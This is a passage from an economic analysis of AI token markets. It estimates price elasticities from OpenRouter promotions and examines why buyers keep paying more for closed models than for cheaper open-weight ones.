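| Daily tokens, compared with before | 5.6 times | 13.8 times | 1.11 times |

For changes this large, the elasticity is the logarithm of the growth in tokens divided by the logarithm of the old price over the new one. Using the deeper discounts, which applied for 16 of the 19 days:

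Terra: ln 5.6 ÷ ln 2.5 = 1.9

Luna: ln 13.8 ÷ ln 10 = 1.1

Both price elasticities exceed one, so customers spent more as prices fell. Terra's customers paid 40% of the launch price per token and bought 5.6 times as many tokens, so they spent 2.2 times as much. Luna's customers paid 10% of the launch price and bought 13.8 times as many tokens, so they spent 1.4 times as much. Serving 13.8 times as many tokens for 1.4 times the money is profitable only if each token costs very little to serve.

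Terra and Luna's combined share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 0.7% to 7.8%. Other developers lost 5.3 percentage points and OpenAI's other models lost 1.9, so about three quarters of the gain came from OpenAI's rivals. Despite losing share, other developers' models together processed slightly more tokens than before, although Anthropic's did not.

Higher spending on two models doesn't mean higher total spending, even though OpenRouter's title refers to the Jevons paradox. If a customer moved a million input tokens from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 25 cents, to Luna, at 10 cents, spending on Luna rose by 10 cents, but total spending fell by 15 cents.

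More than 100,000 customers used Terra or Luna during the promotion. About 32% used them again in the six days after it ended, and 18% used them at least as heavily as before. Both models still cost less than at launch because OpenAI's own price cuts remained in force. Luna cost 80% less than in early July.

The price of both models doubled on 15 August, but their total daily tokens averaged 38% more over the next six days than during the promotion. In a later post, OpenRouter attributed most of the increase to "a few whales", its term for very large customers. If a few customers can raise total use despite a doubling of the price, they may also have accounted for much of the original jump.

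Terra and Luna were also only 18 days old when the promotion began, and new models tend to grow even without a price cut. Sol came out on the same day and grew by only 11%, so launch growth may have been small. Dividing out Sol's growth lowers Terra's elasticity to 1.8 and leaves Luna's at 1.1. But Sol is an imperfect comparison, since some of its users probably moved to Terra and Luna, which were half price. The baseline period also begins a day before any of the models went on sale.

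The price change partway through matters more for Luna. Its average price over all 19 days was 16% of the launch price, not 10%, which would raise its elasticity to 1.4. Daily figures would settle this, but OpenRouter gives only averages for the whole period. News coverage of the 30 July cuts may also have led some customers to try Luna.

Six days is too short to judge loyalty, because a firm that processes its invoices once a month would count as lost. The last day's data may also be incomplete. OpenRouter says it removed "churned" accounts. If those are customers who had stopped using OpenRouter altogether, leaving them out makes retention look better than it was.

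### How far a router represents the market

Nearly all of this evidence comes from OpenRouter, which handles a small part of the market for running models. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) puts its share at just under 1%. OpenRouter has grown since. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* estimates its annualised revenue at $140 million in July 2026. If all of that came from the 5.5% fee that OpenRouter charged in 2025, its customers were spending about $2.5 billion a year. *Financial Times* figures quoted in *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026) put Anthropic's revenue at $65 billion and OpenAI's at over $40 billion. Spending through OpenRouter was therefore about 2% of the two companies' combined revenue, though that revenue includes subscriptions.

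OpenRouter's sample is small, and its users don't resemble AI users as a whole. About half of the tokens it classifies are for programming, and its customers are mostly developers who want to be able to switch models. The sample leaves out large firms with negotiated contracts, as well as people who use ChatGPT or Claude through the companies' own apps and don't pay API prices.

Zhang and colleagues describe OpenRouter's buyers as the part of the market most sensitive to price and model ability, so elasticities measured there probably overstate how readily a bank would change suppliers. They are more useful for judging how a new seller might win its first customers, who are likely to be buyers that can switch suppliers.

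Discounts offered only through a router make it even harder to measure how demand responds to price, because customers can change where they buy without using more tokens. A firm that uses only OpenAI's models normally has no financial reason to go through OpenRouter and pay its fee, but a 50% discount there gives it a strong one.

Suppose OpenAI sells 99 billion Luna tokens a day directly and OpenRouter sells one billion. If 5% of the direct business moves to OpenRouter, OpenRouter's volume rises about sixfold, slightly more than Terra's did. If 13% moves, it rises nearly fourteenfold, like Luna's. In both cases total use of Luna hasn't changed, so its true elasticity is zero and OpenAI has only given existing customers a discount. OpenRouter doesn't report how many of its new Terra and Luna users were already buying from OpenAI, so its figures can't rule this out.

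The same applies to the later half-price offer on Sol. Use of Sol on OpenRouter jumped as soon as the offer began on 17 August, four days before OpenAI cut its direct price. The jump shows that developers noticed the offer, but not that they found more tasks to use Sol for.

The promotions can also mislead researchers who use list prices. In such data, Sol's use jumps on 17 August for no apparent reason. Zhang and colleagues' main elasticity estimate avoids this problem because it uses data only up to May 2026. Studies of summer 2026 will need the prices customers actually paid. OpenAI could measure how demand responds to price much better by offering a discount to randomly chosen customers, wherever they buy, and comparing their total use with that of other customers.

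### The whole market over several years

For the market as a whole, the nearest measurements are of demand for cloud computing, not for tokens. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) cites several. Jiang, Lee and Zomaya estimated an elasticity of 1.2 for Amazon's rented computers in 2013, when the business was young. More recent studies found averages of 0.63 to 0.94 for different groups of rented machines, and about 0.5 in another setting. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026), a forecast of power use, assumes an elasticity of 0.2 to 0.7 for AI, on the grounds that computing is a small part of the value of AI services.

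Growth in use does not give a believable estimate of long-run elasticity. According to Zhang and colleagues, OpenRouter's volume rose from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, while the price of a given ability fell by 71% a year. Dividing the logarithms as before gives an elasticity of about 3. But the average price that customers paid fell by only 17% a year, which gives an elasticity of about 19. Use also grew because models became good enough to work as agents, which use far more tokens, and because OpenRouter became better known.

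Monthly figures also make it hard to isolate the effect of price on demand. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that spending through its router rose by 37% in July even though the average price per token fell, so customers used about 59% more tokens. The same report shows that DeepSeek became the second-largest developer on the router. Part of the fall in the average price probably came from customers choosing cheaper models, so the lower average was a result of what they bought as well as a cause of it.

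The case for a long-run Jevons effect rests mostly on history. *AI keeps getting cheaper your bill keeps going up*, from the Swiss business school IMD, compares AI with internet bandwidth. As sending data became cheap, companies used it for video as well as email, and the volume of data grew faster than the price fell. Something similar could happen if cheap tokens lead firms to automate work they now leave undone. OpenAI made this argument when it cut Luna's price, saying that large-scale document analysis and sorting customer messages could become economical to run broadly.

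New uses respond slowly to a price cut because they need products built around the models, and those take time to develop. In a passage quoted in asator's *KI ist anders*, Demirer and colleagues write that such applications "remain in their infancy" in all but a few industries. A law firm that has no software for reading contracts won't respond to a price cut this month. If it buys some next year, its token use will appear in the figures long after the price cut that made the product worth building.

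## Why many buyers still pay more for closed models

Customers of routers now send most of their tokens to open-weight models but still spend most of their money on closed ones. On AI Gateway, the router of the web-hosting company Vercel, open-weight models accounted for 56% of tokens and 14% of spending in August 2026, according to *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026). Open-weight models are about 90% cheaper than closed ones with similar test scores. Many buyers therefore seem to be paying far more than they need to.

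### Shares of tokens and of spending

The table shows the open-weight share on AI Gateway over five months. The figures up to July come from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) and from the report Vercel published a month later. The last column compares the average price of all other tokens with that of open-weight tokens.

| Month in 2026 | Share of tokens | Share of spending | Price of other tokens (open-weight = 1) |
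|---|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% | about 3 or more |
| June | 29% | under 4% | about 10 or more |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | 6.0 |
| August | 56% | 14% | 7.8 |

By 19 October, the open-weight share of tokens had passed 70%, according to heise online (2026). Vercel calculates spending from list prices, so it misses discounts. It also counts only DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu as open-weight developers, which leaves out open models from companies such as Alibaba.

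Different companies lead OpenRouter's rankings by usage and by spending. In the week to 22 November, six of the nine most-used models were Chinese. They processed 111 trillion tokens, compared with 19 trillion for the three American models, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. But on 30 November, customers spent the most on Google's models, which overtook Anthropic's for the first time in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026). Gemini 4 prices doubled the next day, so some customers may have run work early to avoid the increase.

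Models can rank very differently by tokens processed and by spending because their prices differ. In July, DeepSeek's V4 Flash processed 5.3 trillion tokens a week on OpenRouter at an average of 6 cents per million, while Claude Opus 4.8 processed 2 trillion at $1.37, according to The State of AI's *Open Source Is Winning the Token War* (2026). Customers therefore spent about $318,000 a week on V4 Flash and $2.74 million on Opus.

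Spending shares overstate how widely closed models are used. If closed tokens cost eight times as much as open ones, closed models account for 89% of spending with only half the tokens. The higher price buyers pay for that half still needs explaining.

Outside the routers, the revenue gap looks even wider. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter, while Moonshot's annualized revenue was a little over $1 billion in August. Other hosts also earn money from open models, but nobody has a reliable total. Nathan Lambert, who collects data on the use of open models, calls all the available measurements "incredibly imprecise" (Lambert, 2026, *How big is the open model economy today?*).

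### An estimate of the possible savings

Nagle and Yue studied the question in 2025, when closed models still led in tokens as well as revenue. They combined daily use and prices on OpenRouter from May to September with test scores from Artificial Analysis and LMArena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Closed models had about 80% of the tokens and 96% of the revenue. Weighted by use, open models cost about a sixth as much and scored 90% as high on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The average time open models took to match the best closed score on GPQA fell from 27 weeks in the first half of 2024 to 13 a year later.

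To check whether price and test scores could account for the difference in use, Nagle and Yue fitted this equation to models on sale in July 2025:

log(tokens) = *β*₁ log(price) + *β*₂ (test scores) + *β*₃ (open) + error

The estimates of *β*₃ run from −1.0 to −2.1, so an open model was used 63% to 88% less than a closed model with the same price and test scores. The result was no longer statistically significant in versions that let the effect of test scores differ between open and closed models. The equation also measures use per model, which can mislead when there are more open models than closed ones. If two closed models split half the market and eight open ones split the other half, the average open model is used 75% less, even though buyers don't favour either type.

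Their estimate of savings doesn't have this problem. For each week from June to August, they looked for closed models that an open model beat on both price and test score. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, for example, cost $2 per million input tokens and scored 0.67 on GPQA, while Alibaba's Qwen 235B cost $0.18 and scored 0.75. Yet customers used GPT-4.1 far more. Moving all the beaten models' tokens to better open models would have cut the average price by about 70% and raised test scores by 14%.

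Nagle and Yue then applied the 70% to the whole market for model access and estimated a saving of $24.8 billion for 2025. They took the market's size, $35.1 billion, from a survey of 150 companies by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenRouter. According to the survey, spending was $8.6 billion in the first half of the year, so second-half spending would have to be about three times as high for the total to reach $35.1 billion. Two other methods gave larger estimates of the market, and the full range of estimated savings is $20 billion to $48 billion.

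The saving is real only if test scores measure what buyers value. Reading a 10,000-token contract cost 2 cents with GPT-4.1 and 0.18 cents with Qwen, a difference worth about half a second of a lawyer's time at $120 an hour. Even a slight advantage that the tests missed would justify paying more for GPT-4.1. The calculation also assumes that both models need the same number of tokens for a job and that the cheapest host is good enough, although hosts differ a lot in speed and reliability.

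Nagle and Yue also point out that part of the saving was available from newer, cheaper closed models, so it had little to do with open weights. When they ran the calculation in reverse, moving users of open models to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good, those users' costs rose by only $350 million to $1.23 billion across the market.

### Quality that tests miss

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes the leading models as "nearly indistinguishable" but warns that evaluation tools are struggling. GPQA can no longer separate the best models. In August 2026, the investment firm Activant Capital reported top GPQA scores of 94.6% for closed models and 93.5% for open ones. The gap can be much wider on harder tests. When Artificial Analysis revised its index in October, Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from three points behind Claude Opus 5.5 to 12.

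Small differences in accuracy compound over a long job. Suppose one model gets each step of an agent's work right 99% of the time and another 98%, and any mistake ruins the result. Over 50 steps, the better model succeeds 61% of the time and the other 36%, even though the two would score almost the same on a test of short questions.

Spending on open-weight models is good evidence that buyers will pay more for quality. Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM 5.2 cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models on AI Gateway, yet their developers accounted for over 90% of the growth in open-weight spending in July. Better results on difficult work can explain why these customers paid more. Distrust of open models can't explain it, because they had already accepted open weights from Chinese developers, and DeepSeek is the best known of the three.

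*Tokens Aren't Fungible*, an article by whoisnnamdi, summarises a study by Demirer and colleagues that uses price data from 2025. In the study, test scores alone account for only 10% of the variation in price between models, and knowing the developer adds 13 percentage points after controlling for many other features. The article attributes those 13 points to brand, but a developer's models may also share real strengths that the tests miss, so these figures can't separate reputation from quality.

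### The cost of a failure

A more accurate model can be worth a much higher price when mistakes are expensive. Amazon tested its open-weight model Ergo against Claude Opus 5.5 on coding tasks. According to The Rundown AI, Ergo passed 65% and Opus 85%, at ten times Ergo's cost. Let one attempt with Opus cost *a*, and let each failure cost the buyer *L*. With one attempt per task, the average costs are:

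Opus: *a* + 0.15*L*

Ergo: 0.1*a* + 0.35*L*

Opus is cheaper overall when 0.9*a* < 0.2*L*, or *L* > 4.5*a*, meaning that a failure costs more than 4.5 times as much as one attempt with Opus. The table assumes that an attempt costs $1 with Opus and 10 cents with Ergo.

| Cost of a failure | Average cost with Opus | Average cost with Ergo |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1.00 | $0.10 |
| $2 | $1.30 | $0.80 |
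| $4.50 | $1.68 | $1.68 |
| $50 | $8.50 | $17.60 |

When a programmer costs $120 an hour, a failure that takes 25 minutes to repair costs $50, and Opus costs less than half as much as Ergo for that work. For labelling products in an online shop, where a wrong label might cost a few cents, Ergo is the obvious choice. These numbers come from one test by the company that makes Ergo, and the failure cost above which Opus is cheaper would change with the pass rates.

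Even when failures are expensive, a buyer whose software can check the results can try Ergo first and send only its failures to Opus. That costs 10 cents plus 35% of $1, or 45 cents per task, and at least 85% of tasks pass because Opus attempts every task Ergo fails. This is 55 cents less than using Opus for everything, so the buyer saves money if checking Ergo's work costs less than 55 cents per task. A person paid $120 an hour would have to finish each check in about 16 seconds to stay under that limit. The case for paying more for a closed model is therefore strongest when mistakes are both expensive and hard to spot.

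Vercel's July figures fit this pattern, though they don't measure the cost of mistakes. Back-office agents' share of spending was about two and a half times their share of tokens. For personal assistants, whose users can often spot a bad answer and ask again, DeepSeek's share of tokens more than tripled in a month.

### Switching costs, habit and ignorance

Changing models can involve rewriting instructions, adjusting software and testing the results again. Suppose this takes a programmer a week, or $4,800 at $120 an hour, and cuts the bill for tokens by 84%. A firm that spends $1,000 a month would need almost six months to recover the cost, by which time it might want to change models again. A firm that spends $100,000 a month would recover it in less than two days. Switching costs can explain why small customers stay with a closed model, but not why large ones do. (A lost cache adds to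 the cost only for sessions already under way.)

AI Gateway customers often switch models. Among teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July, three in four changed at least a tenth of their mix of models. Cawley reported in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (2026) that by November, most traffic ran on models less than two months old. Some of these changes are upgrades from one Claude model to the next, but customers also left developers altogether. Google's share of tokens fell from nearly 40% in April to 11% in July, while DeepSeek's rose from under 1% to a quarter.

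Anthropic had over 60% of spending in every month that Vercel measured. Its customers could change models as easily as Google's, by editing one line of code, so the router's switching costs can't explain why Anthropic kept its share. Vercel has an interest in making switching look easy, and customers also have to test a new model, but this was true for Google's customers too.

Claude Fable 5 was unavailable for three weeks because of export controls and returned on 1 July. Its daily use on AI Gateway soon recovered, but nine in ten of the teams using it in July had never used it before. Habit can't explain why these new customers chose such an expensive model. Most of the earlier customers had apparently switched to something else, which suggests that they weren't strongly attached to it either.

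Habit may matter more among buyers who don't use routers. Firms in Microsoft's Azure records typically sent nearly all their tokens to one model, even when they had tried others. Aubakirova and colleagues found that some early users of a new model stay with it much longer than later users, and argued that the first model to solve a customer's problem gets built into the customer's systems. But customers would also stay if the model remained the best one for the job.

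The effect of ignorance is harder to measure. Nagle and Yue met organisations that believed an open model would reveal their data to competitors. They also suspect that some buyers don't know about cheaper models or choose a famous supplier because nobody will blame them for it. These are anecdotes, and any such obstacles have not lasted long on the routers. In December 2025, Aubakirova and colleagues, who work for OpenRouter and one of its investors, wrote that the open-weight share of tokens had reached an "equilibrium" of about 30%. In the week to 22 November 2026, two versions of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash alone processed 38% of OpenRouter's tokens, by Yicai Global's figures. Part of that rise came from better open models, so it doesn't measure how many buyers had been unaware of them.

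### Reliability, data security and Chinese models

A large company may pay extra for a supplier that provides customer support, promises a level of service and accepts legal responsibility when something goes wrong. Nagle and Yue list legal recourse among the possible reasons for choosing closed models, but nobody has measured how much buyers pay for it. A customer can also buy an open model from a large cloud company under the same kind of contract the customer uses to rent servers.

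Buyers of closed models also risk losing access to them, as the suspension of Fable 5 showed. If one host drops an open-weight model, customers can switch to another host or run the model themselves.

Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and buyers may worry about who can read their text. That depends mainly on who runs the model. A law firm that uses DeepSeek's API to review contracts sends them to a company in China, but it can keep them in-house by running DeepSeek's weights on its own server. Regulators can make the same distinction. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, but the order did not prohibit the use of its weights. Nagle and Yue found that some organisations confuse using a Chinese company's service with running its model themselves, and fear that foreign agents could intercept their requests even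 when the model runs locally.

A cautious firm may avoid Chinese open-weight models even when it can run them on its own servers. It may not trust how they were trained, particularly for an agent that writes code or can send data over the internet. The US government has also considered ways to block or discourage the use of Chinese models, so a firm that builds on one might have to replace it at short notice.

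Customers of routers don't seem to share these worries. In Aubakirova and colleagues' data, open models from China averaged 13.0% of weekly tokens and those from other countries 13.7%. All four of the developers that Vercel counts as open-weight are Chinese, so Chinese models account for the entire rise to 56% of tokens on AI Gateway. Banks, hospitals and governments rarely buy through routers and may behave differently. If they adopt Amazon's Ergo after rejecting Chinese models of similar ability and price, their objection was probably to the country of origin.

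### Moving from closed to open models

Jesse Zhang, the head of Decagon, which sells AI agents for customer service, has a different explanation. He argues that companies use an expensive frontier model to test whether an idea works, then move the finished product to a cheap open one. "The frontier labs will keep owning discovery", he wrote, while open models would increasingly run the products (The State of AI). If he is right, a buyer may pay the higher price of a closed model for only a few months per product.

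Suppose a firm starts one new product a month. Each uses the same number of tokens and costs $1,000 a month on a closed model for its first three months, then $100 a month on an open one.

| After | Products on closed / open models | Open share of tokens | Open share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3 / 9 | 75% | 23% |
| 24 months | 3 / 21 | 88% | 41% |

Closed models can continue to receive most of the firm's spending this way, even though every product eventually moves off them, as long as the firm keeps starting new products. If it stopped, it would no longer be paying for closed models within three months.

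Decagon is switching to lighter, cheaper models, and Lindy, a start-up, moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek in June 2026. Lindy's chief executive expected to save millions of dollars within months. These two examples don't show how common such switches are, and Zhang offered little other data.

Vercel's data on thousands of teams are more useful. In July, a quarter of teams cut their average cost per token by more than 30%, as Zhang would expect, but another quarter saw theirs rise by at least 20%. The teams whose costs fell had typically been paying more than average, and those whose costs rose had been paying less, so some of the change may just be a return to normal after unusual months.

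Vercel also describes the demand for Kimi K3 as "new rather than diverted", which seems to contradict Zhang. But its evidence is that older Kimi models lost little traffic when K3 launched. That doesn't rule out customers moving to K3 from Claude or GPT.

Other researchers describe patterns that don't fit Zhang's account. Aubakirova and colleagues' argument about early users implies that a successful product keeps using the model that first made it work. Nagle and Yue mention that developers may experiment with open models but use closed ones in the finished product. Demirer and colleagues found that buyers switched to better models as prices fell.

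Cheap and expensive models may serve different kinds of work, with few products moving between them. That would also explain why open models have grown while spending on closed ones has held steady. To find out whether products switch, a router would have to track individual products from their first requests and record which model each one used a year later.
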